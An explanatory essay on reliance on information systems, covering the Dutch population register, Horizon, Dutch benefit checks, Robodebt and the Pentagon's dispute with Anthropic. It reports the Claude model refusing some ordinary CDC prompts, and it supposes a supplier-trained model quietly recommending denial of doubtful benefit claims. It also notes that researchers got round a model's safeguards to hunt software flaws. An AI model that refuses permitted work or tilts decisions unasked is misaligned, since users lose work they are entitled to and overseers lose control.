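Critics of precaution describe it, in the words of a Cambridge Network summary, as a blunt instrument for killing new technologies. Their stronger argument is that refusing a technology means keeping whatever people use instead, which may be worse. A ban on CFCs in 1930 would have left poisonous gases in people's kitchens, and builders valued asbestos because it slowed fires.

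Nuclear power is the critics' most important example. The risk analyst John Graham argued that caution after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 stopped the United States from building reactors and left it deeply dependent on fossil fuels. Hansen and Tickner reply that the decline began earlier, for financial reasons. By late 1975, power companies had deferred 122 of 191 planned reactors and cancelled nine. This weakens the claim that caution alone stopped construction, but caution may still have done harm. Their reply leaves out the deaths from coal smoke that more reactors might have prevented.

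The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* attributes much of the opposition to vested interests, and to scientists who demand very strong evidence before accepting that something causes harm. The history of leaded petrol is good reason to suspect vested interests, but an industry with selfish motives can still be right about the cost of a particular rule.

The four genuine false alarms caused fairly small losses, with one exception. The United States put warning labels on the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats, by a mechanism that does not seem to apply to humans. Regulators delayed the use of radiation to kill germs in food. The government encouraged farmers to plant extra maize in 1971 as a precaution against a crop disease, which then returned in a milder form. People had alternatives to saccharin and irradiated food, which limited the losses.

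The exception was swine flu. In early 1976 a new strain infected 12 soldiers at an American army base and one died. The strain resembled the one that had killed tens of millions in 1918, and President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when doctors noticed cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a rare disease of the nerves. It affected between one in 100,000 and one in 200,000 of those vaccinated, compared with fewer than one in a million other people. The epidemic never came, and the government spent over 100 million dollars on the programme and another 83 million on compensation.

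This was both a false alarm and a late-emerging harm, because the precaution was itself a new product given to millions of people. By the rule of three, a trial would have needed at least 300,000 people to rule out a side effect as common as one in 100,000. One government adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until an epidemic began. Others privately rejected the idea because distribution might take too long, and the committee never properly discussed it.

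## Population registers, Horizon and automated benefit checks

An information system can do harm through what people use it for or how readily they believe it, whereas leaded petrol, CFCs and asbestos did harm because of what they were made of. The table compares five cases: two sets of population records, the accounting software in Britain's post offices, and two schemes for checking welfare payments. Only the Dutch benefit checks used machine learning, in which software derives its rules from past examples.

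| System | Machine learning | Controller | Who could see the harm | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch population register | No | Dutch officials, then the German occupiers | Jews, and the officials who kept the cards | The occupiers, or officials willing to disobey |
| US census of 1940 | No | Census Bureau | Almost nobody outside the government | The bureau, the president or Congress |
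| Horizon, Britain | No | Post Office and Fujitsu | Postmasters, and staff who knew of the faults | The Post Office, ministers or the courts |
| Childcare benefit checks, Netherlands | In part | Tax authority | Parents, their lawyers and some officials | The tax authority, ministers or the courts |
| Robodebt, Australia | No | Department of Human Services | People who received demands, and some officials | Ministers or the courts |

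### The Dutch population register

In 1936 the Netherlands introduced a uniform system of personal cards. Each municipality kept one card for every resident, listing details such as address, family and religion, and forwarded it when the person moved. Officials used the cards for everyday administration, such as drawing up lists of voters. Jacobus Lentz, the civil servant who inspected the registers, was proud of their accuracy and kept improving the system after Germany invaded in May 1940.

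Lentz designed an identity card that was very hard to forge. In January 1941 the occupiers ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register, and about 160,000 people did. Officials could check their answers against the cards. That May, Amsterdam's statistics office drew a map of the city with a dot for every ten Jews. Trains began taking Jews from the Netherlands to Auschwitz in July 1942.

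About 75% of the Jews in the Netherlands died in the Holocaust, compared with about 40% in Belgium and 25% in France. The Netherlands had about 140,000 Jews by the occupiers' definition, so at the Belgian rate about 49,000 fewer would have died. *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001), a study of how governments have misused population data, treats the Dutch population register as an important part of the explanation. Historians disagree about how much of the difference the register explains.

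In the Netherlands, as in Belgium and France, the occupiers got their list mainly by ordering Jews to report themselves. The Paris police compiled a card index of about 150,000 Jews without a register like the Dutch one. In *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival*, Marnix Croes (2006) found that survival differed widely between Dutch municipalities, though all of them kept the same kind of cards. Croes puts more weight on how hard the German security police and their Dutch helpers hunted for people in hiding. Pim Griffioen and Ron Zeller compared the Netherlands with its neighbours and emphasise how the Germans organised the deportations. The German police faced fewer constraints in the Netherlands than in France, and trains were leaving almost every week before many people had found somewhere to hide.

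The register was most useful against people who stayed at home. By one estimate, about 28,000 Jews went into hiding and about 16,000 of them survived. Their cards did not show where they were hiding, but police could compare forged papers with the official record, which made a false identity harder to keep up. The register probably contributed to many deaths. The differences between municipalities show that other causes also mattered a great deal, and nobody has separated the register's effect from theirs.

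In March 1943 a Dutch resistance group set fire to the Amsterdam population registry, but destroyed only about 15% of the cards, and the Germans executed twelve of the people involved. In April 1944, after most of the deportations had taken place, British aircraft bombed the building in The Hague that held the central identity card records. The resistance had requested the raid, which killed about 60 people.

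The murders were driven by malice, but many officials who wished nobody dead also kept the cards up to date, perhaps partly because people relied on them. Food rationing depended on registration, so an official who destroyed the cards could have disrupted supplies for the whole town, and a person who disappeared from the records could no longer buy food legally.

### The US census

The American government depended much less on its census. Within days of the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the Census Bureau began using people's 1940 census answers to produce tables of where Japanese Americans lived. Seltzer and Anderson found that the bureau gave the army counts for areas as small as a city block and lent it a statistician to help plan the removals. The army sent about 120,000 people to camps, most of them American citizens. After Seltzer and Anderson presented this work in 2000,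 the bureau's director apologised.

The bureau still maintained that it had not handed over individual answers. In 2007 Seltzer and Anderson published evidence that in August 1943 it had given the Secret Service the names and addresses of 79 people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. The disclosure was probably legal, because Congress had suspended the confidentiality of census answers in 1942. It took 64 years to come to light, an extreme case of how secrecy can delay the discovery that officials have repurposed a system.

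The internment could have gone ahead without the census. The army put up notices ordering Japanese Americans to report, and nearly all of them did. The army used the census counts to estimate how many people to expect in each district, which probably made the removals quicker and more thorough. Reliance added very little, since the Census Bureau could have refused to provide the counts and carried on with its other work. The weakness was that Congress could withdraw the census's promise of secrecy after people had answered.

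### Horizon's false shortfalls

Horizon is the software that records sales and keeps the accounts in British post offices, most of which postmasters run under contract. The harm began with errors in those accounts and the Post Office's refusal to admit them, without anyone repurposing the system. According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), the Post Office began installing Horizon in about September 1999 and finished roughly two years later. Some employees of the supplier, Fujitsu, already knew that faults in the software could make it show losses that had never happened.

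Computer Weekly reports that the Post Office and Fujitsu agreed to go ahead with the Horizon rollout before fixing a fault that affected the integrity of the accounts. They planned to manage the fault with existing processes and tools. Payments under the contract depended on installing Horizon in enough branches, so waiting for a repair could have delayed them.

Postmasters complained about Horizon almost as soon as they had it. The Post Office held them liable for the apparent losses, and between 2000 and 2013 it also prosecuted many of them in England and Wales for theft, fraud or false accounting. Prosecutors in Scotland and Northern Ireland relied on Horizon too. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) gives a reported total of more than 900 convictions. The inquiry found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the first version of Horizon made errors,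 while the Post Office maintained that Horizon's data was always accurate.

Some postmasters went to prison or became bankrupt, and many paid back money that had never been missing. The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reports that at least 59 people contemplated suicide, and that the inquiry considered it a "real possibility" that 13 had killed themselves because of what happened to them.

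Horizon could have been right nearly all the time and still have produced mostly false accusations. In a hypothetical example, 10,000 branches each submit accounts every month, and a fault creates a false shortfall in one set of accounts out of 2,000. That makes 60 false shortfalls a year. If 40 postmasters a year really steal, 60% of shortfalls are false, even though the software gets 99.95% of the accounts right. If a court knows only that the system is very reliable and convicts on that basis, most of the people it convicts will be innocent.

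### The presumption that computers work

English law once required prosecutors who wanted to use a document produced by a computer to show that the computer had been working properly or that any fault had not affected the document. Parliament repealed this rule on the advice of the Law Commission. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that since 2000 courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The change came as Horizon was being rolled out to every branch.

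A defendant who shows that the software may have gone wrong puts the burden of proof back on the prosecution. But the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records of Horizon's faults. Most postmasters could offer only a loss they couldn't explain, which looked like theft to the Post Office.

The old rule might not have protected the defendants, because the Post Office insisted that Horizon was reliable and could have told a court so under either rule. Defendants most needed the fault records, and a new presumption would help them only if prosecutors also had to hand over those records.

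The ministry asked in January 2025 whether the presumption was still fit for purpose. It suggested that any reform should cover evidence generated by software, including AI, but not photographs or text messages that a device merely stores. The Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* called for urgent reform, citing revelations that the courts service had covered up a fault that caused evidence to disappear. After peers debated an amendment, the minister Lord Stockwood said work was under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion", according to Global Relay's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*.

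### How postmasters proved their case

Each postmaster saw only one branch's losses, and the faults were intermittent. In 2009 a group of them formed the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance, and by 2016 about 555 people were ready to sue together. Suing together let their lawyers compare many branches and demand documents that no single defendant had obtained. In 2019 the High Court found that Horizon contained "bugs, errors and defects" and that there was a material risk that these had caused the shortfalls. It also found that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely.

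Most convictions still stood four years later. Public anger rose sharply after a television drama about the postmasters aired in January 2024, and that May Parliament passed an act that quashed convictions in bulk. By 30 September 2026 the government and the Post Office had paid about £1.73 billion to more than 14,000 claimants, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

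The inquiry's published volume covers the suffering and the compensation. Five more will cover who knew what and when. In July the inquiry's chair said that these were still some months from publication (Williams, 2026, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*). He must first warn the people and institutions he criticises in them, and consider their replies.

Reliance on Horizon made the original negligence worse in at least one way. Branches that had kept their accounts on paper now kept them in Horizon, so postmasters had no separate record to check it against. This reliance may also have given the Post Office a motive for denial. Admitting that Horizon showed losses that had not occurred would have cast doubt on every earlier conviction and on the accounts of a network that could not trade without it.

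But this dependence did not force the Post Office to prosecute anyone. It stopped its own prosecutions in 2013 and kept using Horizon. Telling defendants about the known faults would have cost far less than replacing the system, and it would have prevented many of the worst harms.

### Why Horizon is still in service

Post offices were still using a version of Horizon in late 2026, seven years after the High Court's judgment, although the Post Office had twice tried to replace it. In 2015 it began a project to move to IBM, but returned to Fujitsu when the work became complicated. After the judgment it tried to build its own replacement, which it later abandoned. Computer Weekly's *Eradicating Fujitsu and Horizon from the Post Office, step by step* quotes the current chairman's view that this second project was "set up to fail", largely because the Post Office chose to build the software in-house.

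Meanwhile, the Post Office kept extending its contract with Fujitsu. In 2021 it extended the contract to March 2024, with an option for another year. It then extended it to March 2026, and in November 2025 to March 2027 for a further £41 million. The contract was originally worth about £847 million, and with extensions and inflation its total value has reached £2.48 billion.

The Post Office's *1 Year Extension of the Horizon Services Agreement* (2025) explains why it could not change supplier in time. Horizon combines five systems, for banking, financial services, government services, mail and retail, written in outdated programming languages. Changing supplier would mean transferring data and know-how, disrupting branches and paying for two systems at once. The benefits agency's switching cost included much the same items. The Post Office had a legal reason to stress these difficulties,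 because it could extend the contract without competition only if changing supplier was impractical. Still, two failed attempts to replace Horizon suggest that the difficulties were real.

Paul Anastassi, who took charge of the Post Office's technology in 2025, told Computer Weekly that Horizon has more than 80 components and that Fujitsu manages only about half of them. Replacing the counter screens therefore leaves most of the work undone. A government spokesperson quoted in The London Economic's *Post Office pay £47m to extend Horizon IT contract for another year* attributed the continued use of Horizon to "past under-investment". Both explanations can be true, since an old system becomes harder to replace when it is neglected.

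By August 2026 the Post Office had signed contracts with all the main suppliers for a third attempt to replace Horizon. The consulting company Accenture will take over running Horizon from Fujitsu and build the new system's back end. OneView Commerce (2026), an American retail software company, will supply the counter system under a £141 million contract, and Escher will provide software for setting up individual transactions. The Post Office can therefore stop depending on Fujitsu first and then, more slowly, on Horizon itself.

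The dates for Fujitsu's departure and the end of Horizon are uncertain. Early in 2026 Anastassi expected Fujitsu to be gone by summer 2027 and every trace of Horizon by 2030, probably sooner. The BBC's *Post Office Horizon IT contract extended for another year* cites sources who thought Fujitsu's contract could run until 2028. When the last suppliers signed, the Post Office's *All suppliers now in place for Horizon replacement programme* promised a phased introduction but gave no timetable. The Post Office had also said that Fujitsu would keep supporting Horizon until the two agreed a formal exit.

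Postmasters may still be at some risk from Horizon. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry began by assuming that the present version, in use since 2017, was much more robust than earlier ones. After hearing from Fujitsu and from postmasters who use it, the chair warned that this assumption may no longer be wholly justified.

### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an advance towards the cost of childcare and checks later whether they were entitled to it. After a fraud scandal in 2013, it began looking much harder for cheats. One of its tools was a risk model trained on past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect. The model gave each application a score between 0 and 1, and an official checked those with the highest scores.

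The model used whether an applicant was Dutch as one of its indicators. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how this exposed foreign nationals to more scrutiny, and how officials received high scores without being told what had caused them. Officials therefore could not tell a suspicious application from one that merely resembled earlier suspects. The model could also reinforce its own errors. If officials check one group more often, they find more mistakes in that group, and a model trained on the results will rate the group as even riskier.

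Machine learning was only part of the problem. Many of the families came under suspicion because investigators distrusted their childminding agency and stopped payments to all its clients. In a well-known case in Eindhoven, this affected about 300 families whom the model had not selected.

The repayment rules made the consequences severe. A parent who had received €15,000 in a year but could not prove they had paid a €500 contribution might have to return the whole €15,000. If officials decided that the mistake was deliberate or grossly negligent, they also refused the parent an affordable payment plan. Parents lost homes and jobs, and some marriages broke up. More than a thousand children of affected parents went into care, though how often the debts were the reason is disputed.

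Parents could see the harm immediately, but few could find out what they had done wrong. Some who asked for their files received pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out. A lawyer for the Eindhoven families, Eva González Pérez, pieced together the pattern from her clients' cases. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the tax authority, and one of the authority's own legal advisers warned that it had acted wrongly and should compensate parents. Managers did not act on this advice. The matter became public only after two members of parliament and reporters at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL persistently pursued it.

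The courts might have stopped it sooner, but until October 2019 the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted that the law required full repayment. It then changed its interpretation. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month. It had already promised victims at least €30,000 each, and tens of thousands of parents have since qualified.

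The tax authority stopped using the risk model in 2020. Parliament softened the repayment rules, the data protection authority fined the tax authority for discrimination, and the government opened a public register of the algorithms it uses. Changing the benefit itself has been slower. The government planned to pay childcare providers directly from 2025, which would spare parents the risk of large debts, but by 2024 it had put off the full reform until 2029. Millions of people had arranged their work and childcare around the old system, while nobody outside the tax authority needed the risk model.

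Besides making the model hard to give up, the tax authority's reliance on it therefore let officials suspect families without having a reason, on a scale that no team of investigators could have matched. An official who picks out a family by hand has to have a reason, and a colleague can ask what it is.

### Why Robodebt was easier to stop

Robodebt was an Australian scheme for finding people who had received too much in welfare payments. The government began testing it in 2015 and expanded it the next year. It used ordinary arithmetic, with no machine learning. A computer took a person's annual income from the tax office, divided it by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported to the welfare office each fortnight.

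This works only for people with a steady income. Someone who earned 26,000 Australian dollars in the first half of the year, then earned nothing and claimed benefits in the second half, would correctly have reported no income while on benefits. Averaged over the year, those earnings come to 1,000 dollars a fortnight, so the person appeared to have hidden 1,000 dollars in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. The person then had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

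Before Robodebt, staff treated such a mismatch as a reason to investigate, and often asked the employer for details. Robodebt omitted most of that work, and the number of people contacted rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging income in this way was probably unlawful. From 2017 some members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals said the same, but the department did not appeal those decisions, so no higher court ruled on the question and the scheme continued. Victoria Legal Aid then supported test cases in the Federal Court. In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts from averages alone, and a few days later it conceded one of the cases. It agreed to a first settlement worth about 1.8 billion dollars, including repaid and cancelled debts. A royal commission in 2023 called Robodebt "a crude and cruel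 mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In 2025 the government agreed to pay a further 475 million dollars in compensation.

Australia could end the scheme quickly once it decided to, mainly because nothing else depended on it. Benefits continued to reach people on the same day as before, whereas a post office that switched off Horizon would have had to close its counter. Benefits staff also still knew how to investigate a mismatch by asking for payslips.

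The fault was also easier to prove than Horizon's errors. Anyone could repeat the division by 26 on paper, and the same mistake ran through hundreds of thousands of cases, so one test case could undermine them all. Horizon's errors were intermittent and varied between branches, and the system's records belonged to the people who denied the errors.

How easily a system can be switched off does not fully explain how long it lasts, though. The Dutch tax authority could also have switched off its risk model without interrupting payments, yet kept it for about seven years, compared with about four for Robodebt. The courts may explain part of the difference. Dutch judges accepted the harsh repayment rules for years, while Australian ministers had no good legal defence once a case reached the Federal Court.

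The government kept Robodebt for four years, although the welfare office had never lost the ability to work without it and the switching cost S in the benefits agency's exit rule was close to zero. Robodebt continued because ministers had relied on the expected savings when they drew up their budgets. The people it wrongly accused were mostly too poor to sue, and the government gave so little weight to the harm that it still saw a reason to stay.

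## How reliance gives power to those who control an AI system

When a system is harder to abandon than Robodebt was, the institutions that use it will tolerate a lot to keep it, which gives its controller power over them. The controller can use this power by threatening to withdraw the system, setting the terms on which others use it, shaping what it produces, or looking at the data that users enter.

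### What a dependent user will accept

Suppose the supplier of the benefits agency's system makes a new demand, such as a higher price or the right to keep copies of case files. The agency will give in if the demand burdens it less than leaving would. In the earlier example, giving up AI altogether cost the agency 20 million in the first year and 100 million in the fifth. Switching to a rival's AI system cost less, 15 million in the first year and 38 million in the fifth. The agency would pay mainly for data, integrations, recertification and contracts, and would not have to rehire assessors or restore the old legal deadline. By the fifth year, the supplier can therefore impose burdens of up to 38 million if a suitable rival exists, and up to 100 million if none does.

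A threat to withdraw the system is powerful because a sudden stop usually does more harm than a planned move to another system. A rival that needs a year to install its own system can't help claimants whose rent is due next week. The threat must also be believable. A supplier that cut off 400,000 households would lose the contract and frighten its other customers, so the agency might assume it won't follow through and refuse its demands. The threat is more believable when the customer is small, or when someone other than the supplier decides whether to withdraw the system.

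Terms of use can protect people. For example, a ban on political searches would have helped the opposition donors if somebody had enforced it. A customer that can't leave its supplier has to accept the terms, good or bad, but a customer with a choice of suppliers can look for one that allows what it wants. Competition therefore weakens both harmful and protective terms, unless every supplier insists on the same term.

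Suppliers also train models to refuse some requests and to favor certain answers when their instructions leave a question open. If the agency's model recommended denying doubtful claims, and 2% of claims were doubtful, this tendency would decide the claims of 8,000 households without anyone having ordered it. The agency could detect the tendency more easily if it had a rival model to run the same claims through and compare results. But an agency that could not practically switch suppliers would have little reason to make that comparison.

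Whoever runs the system may also be able to see what users put into it. An institution that relies on the system gives it more tasks, so there is more to see, and it is less able to refuse if the supplier wants to keep records for longer. It could switch to a rival that keeps no records, but it could not take back the copies the old supplier already had. Switching would also not protect it from a government that can demand records from every supplier.

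### Chokepoints and surveillance in networks

Two of these powers are older than AI. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) describes how governments exploit the networks that carry the world's money and information. These networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs because they become more useful as more people join them. A government with authority over a hub can read what passes through it and can stop others from using it. Farrell and Newman call the first power the panopticon effect, after Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every cell, and the second the chokepoint effect.

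One of their main examples is SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to arrange international payments. In the 1970s, a large New York bank was developing its own system, and its competitors worried about becoming dependent on it. A group of European and American banks built SWIFT instead and ran it as a cooperative. About 500 firms in 22 countries used it in 1977, and by 2016 about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries did. The banks had avoided depending on a competitor, but they now depended on a hub that governments could use. Lawfare describes both effects. After the attacks of September 2001, American agencies used intelligence from SWIFT to go after groups that financed terrorists, and in 2012 the United States and Europe forced SWIFT to cut off Iranian banks.

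Farrell and Newman argue that a government needs both jurisdiction over a hub and domestic laws that let officials give the hub orders. The United States had laws that let it demand information from internet hubs but not cut other countries off, so it had only the panopticon effect. Farrell and Newman's theory is about states, but Drezner's *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (2020) defines the idea more broadly to cover any actor that exploits its position in a network, which could include a company.

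The ministry benefited from a small version of the panopticon effect when it searched claimants' bank statements. It didn't have to collect them, because claimants had already sent them to the agency.

An AI model is only partly a hub, though. A bank that left SWIFT would lose its connection to the banks still on it, but a hospital can change models even if other hospitals don't. Most AI customers are more like ordinary buyers, who are vulnerable if they have no substitute supplier. The comparison with SWIFT fits better where many organisations reach a model through one shared platform, or where most of the leading suppliers are subject to one government.

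### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to 200 million dollars. Early in March 2026 Anthropic was still the only AI company with models on the department's classified systems, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Much of Claude's use there was through the Maven Smart System, a platform run by the defence company Palantir that organises intelligence and helps officers choose targets.

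The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute began. Anthropic's terms for the military had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human involvement. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two.

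On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, gave the company until five o'clock on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which no American company had been before. Or he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs.

Anthropic refused on the 26th. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), called the two threats contradictory in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential. But a customer can fear a supplier because it needs the supplier's product, and the two threats together are good evidence of how much the Pentagon had come to rely on Claude.

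On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. He threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help during that period. Hegseth added that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The next day the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and the American military used Claude in the war.

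Civilian agencies could mostly comply at once. The government's personnel office blocked Claude on the day of the order, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The health department had to ask its staff which of their work depended on Claude.

### Whose purposes

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. MeriTalk reports that the acting Attorney General, Todd Blanche, later made the same argument, writing that operational control belongs to the president and the department, not to a technology company. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* gives the best version of this argument. It argues that a company that benefits from being embedded in military systems should not keep a private veto over lawful operations, because officials answer to the public and companies don't.

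Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, complained that its leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call for permission whenever it wanted an exception to a restriction. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. According to press reports cited in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department before the February order that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

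Amodei accepted that the government makes military decisions, but argued that the law has not caught up with AI. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. A contract for all lawful uses could therefore permit something very close to mass surveillance. Amodei thought that fully autonomous weapons might one day be necessary, but objected to them mainly because he thought current models were not reliable enough to run them.

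Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to DW. If so, the restrictions would have barely constrained it, and the dispute was mostly about who decides how the AI can be used. Fortune (2026) suggested that the two sides may have defined "autonomous" and "surveillance" differently. Anthropic complained that the proposed compromise wording would have let the department ignore the safeguards whenever it wanted.

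The argument from accountability is strong for operations that Congress and voters can judge, but weaker for secret surveillance of the voters themselves, who can't punish officials for something they don't know about. Even so, a company's terms are a poor substitute for a law, because Anthropic could have dropped its restrictions at any time, as it had already dropped others, and no competitor had to adopt them.

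### What Anthropic could do to a working model

Michael warned in a memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic gave the California court evidence that it could do neither, and the government did not rebut it. The military's copies of Claude run on systems that Anthropic does not control. Once a copy is in place, the company cannot change it, shut it down or read the prompts that officers type. Its two restrictions existed only in the contract, so the company could not prevent a breach or directly detect one.

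Of the four powers, this left Anthropic with its contract terms and its influence over how future versions behave. Training can cause a model to refuse requests. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. Anthropic then worked with the agency to fix this, and the court found no sign that anyone had meant harm. But a government lawyer, Eric Hamilton, told the court that next time Anthropic might manipulate the software instead of just objecting, as the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* reports.

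Two courts reached opposite results, partly because they applied different laws. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had acted illegally. The law it applied concerns sabotage by an "adversary", and the judge found that officials were mainly punishing Anthropic for criticising them. She also pointed out that the department and outside companies test each new version before anyone uses it, and that the government had not explained why those tests would miss a hidden fault.

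On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation by two votes to one. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law in this case covers "any person" who might manipulate a product, and that the majority held that training restrictions into Claude counts as manipulation whatever the motive. When Anthropic argued that it had no kill switch, the judges replied that the department could not use AI systems "trapped in amber". A customer can keep an old version that nobody can tamper with, but that version will fall behind, and the customer will eventually have to trust its supplier again.

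This is a real weakness for any AI company's customers, not just Anthropic's. Neomi Rao, one of the majority judges, called the model "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In California the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other such model, and the department's new suppliers also train their models.

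A large customer can also put pressure on a supplier. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Anthropic told the appeals court it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It had enough other business to refuse anyway, but a smaller company might not. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

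### Removing Claude

In early March the department's chief information officer gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems, including those for nuclear weapons and missile defence. She would consider exemptions only for critical work that had no viable alternative.

People who knew the systems expected replacing Claude to take longer. Joe Saunders, the head of a government contractor, estimated in a Reuters report carried by Military Times that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months. Palantir had to rebuild parts of Maven, which relied on prompts and automated workflows built with Anthropic's coding tool. Some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel. Others put off the change because they were still using Claude, and one agency's chief information officer planned to go slowly, hoping the two sides would settle.

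On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved to other models, and that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, also quotes his opinion that Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude. On 5 October the department announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

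That announcement was a reply to questions from the BBC, whose report MyJoyOnline republished. Several people familiar with the department's use of AI had told the BBC that Claude was still in use the week before, for analysis and in operations against Iran. They described it as embedded in Maven, which is hard to reconcile with Michael's account. Michael had led the dispute with Anthropic, so he had a reason to make the move look easy. Many of the BBC's sources were anonymous, and some were contractors or former officials who may have seen only part of the system. Both accounts could be true if Palantir had moved Maven's standard functions while some analysts kept feeding its data to Claude. Lauren Kahn, an analyst and former defence official, took the delay as a sign that Claude had been difficult to remove from Maven.

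Even by its own account, the department finished more than a month after its deadline. The whole process still took 220 days, far less time than Saunders estimated. Few institutions could move that quickly, because few have a presidential order behind them and several large AI companies competing for the work.

### Other models, the same reliance

The Pentagon replaced Claude mainly with OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, and it has also signed a contract with Google. The switch ended its dependence on Anthropic, but it relies on AI as much as before. Michael called relying on a single model a mistake and wanted to use several in future, a common safeguard against dependence on one supplier.

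Reliance on AI may even have grown during the move. One official told Vincent that staff were no longer welcome to bring work into the office unless they had run it through AI at least once. During the war with Iran, retired admiral Mark Montgomery told CBS News that the military was processing roughly a thousand potential targets a day, with AI doing work that used to take people days. The military can keep up that pace with another company's model, but not with analysts working in Excel.

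The seven months therefore measure what it takes to change supplier, like the benefits agency's 38 million. They are very little evidence of what it would take to work without AI, which is the equivalent of the agency's 100 million. The department could change supplier instead of giving up AI because Anthropic had rivals. Hegseth had told Anthropic in February that the department had many other vendors to choose from, and he was right, though in wartime he still couldn't use them straight away.

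Competition also meant that Anthropic's restrictions did not outlast its contract. People who think the restrictions protected Americans from surveillance will see this as a loss, while those who think they were an improper veto will see it as a success for competition. Either way, the supplier's purposes were fairly easy to override. The purposes of a government that can choose among obedient suppliers would be much harder to override, though whether anyone could entrench such power indefinitely is a separate question.

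### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 many of Anthropic's customers lost access to its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a US government order. The order, which Anthropic received on 12 June, invoked export-control law and required the company to keep all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using the two models. According to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department.

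Fable and Mythos were versions of one underlying model. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable's safeguards that let them use the model to look for software flaws. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that other public models could find the same flaws, and that the government had offered only verbal evidence.

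This case is closer to the chokepoint effect than anything in the Pentagon dispute. The government had jurisdiction over the supplier, and export-control law gave it a power it had lacked with the internet, to cut people off. National Law Review calls the order the first known use of these powers against a particular frontier model. The order was aimed at foreigners but also cut off Americans.

Customers could switch to rival suppliers in the meantime. Those suppliers would have been less help if the government had sent the same order to OpenAI, Google and xAI, which are all American companies. A customer abroad would then have needed a non-American model or one it could run on its own machines.

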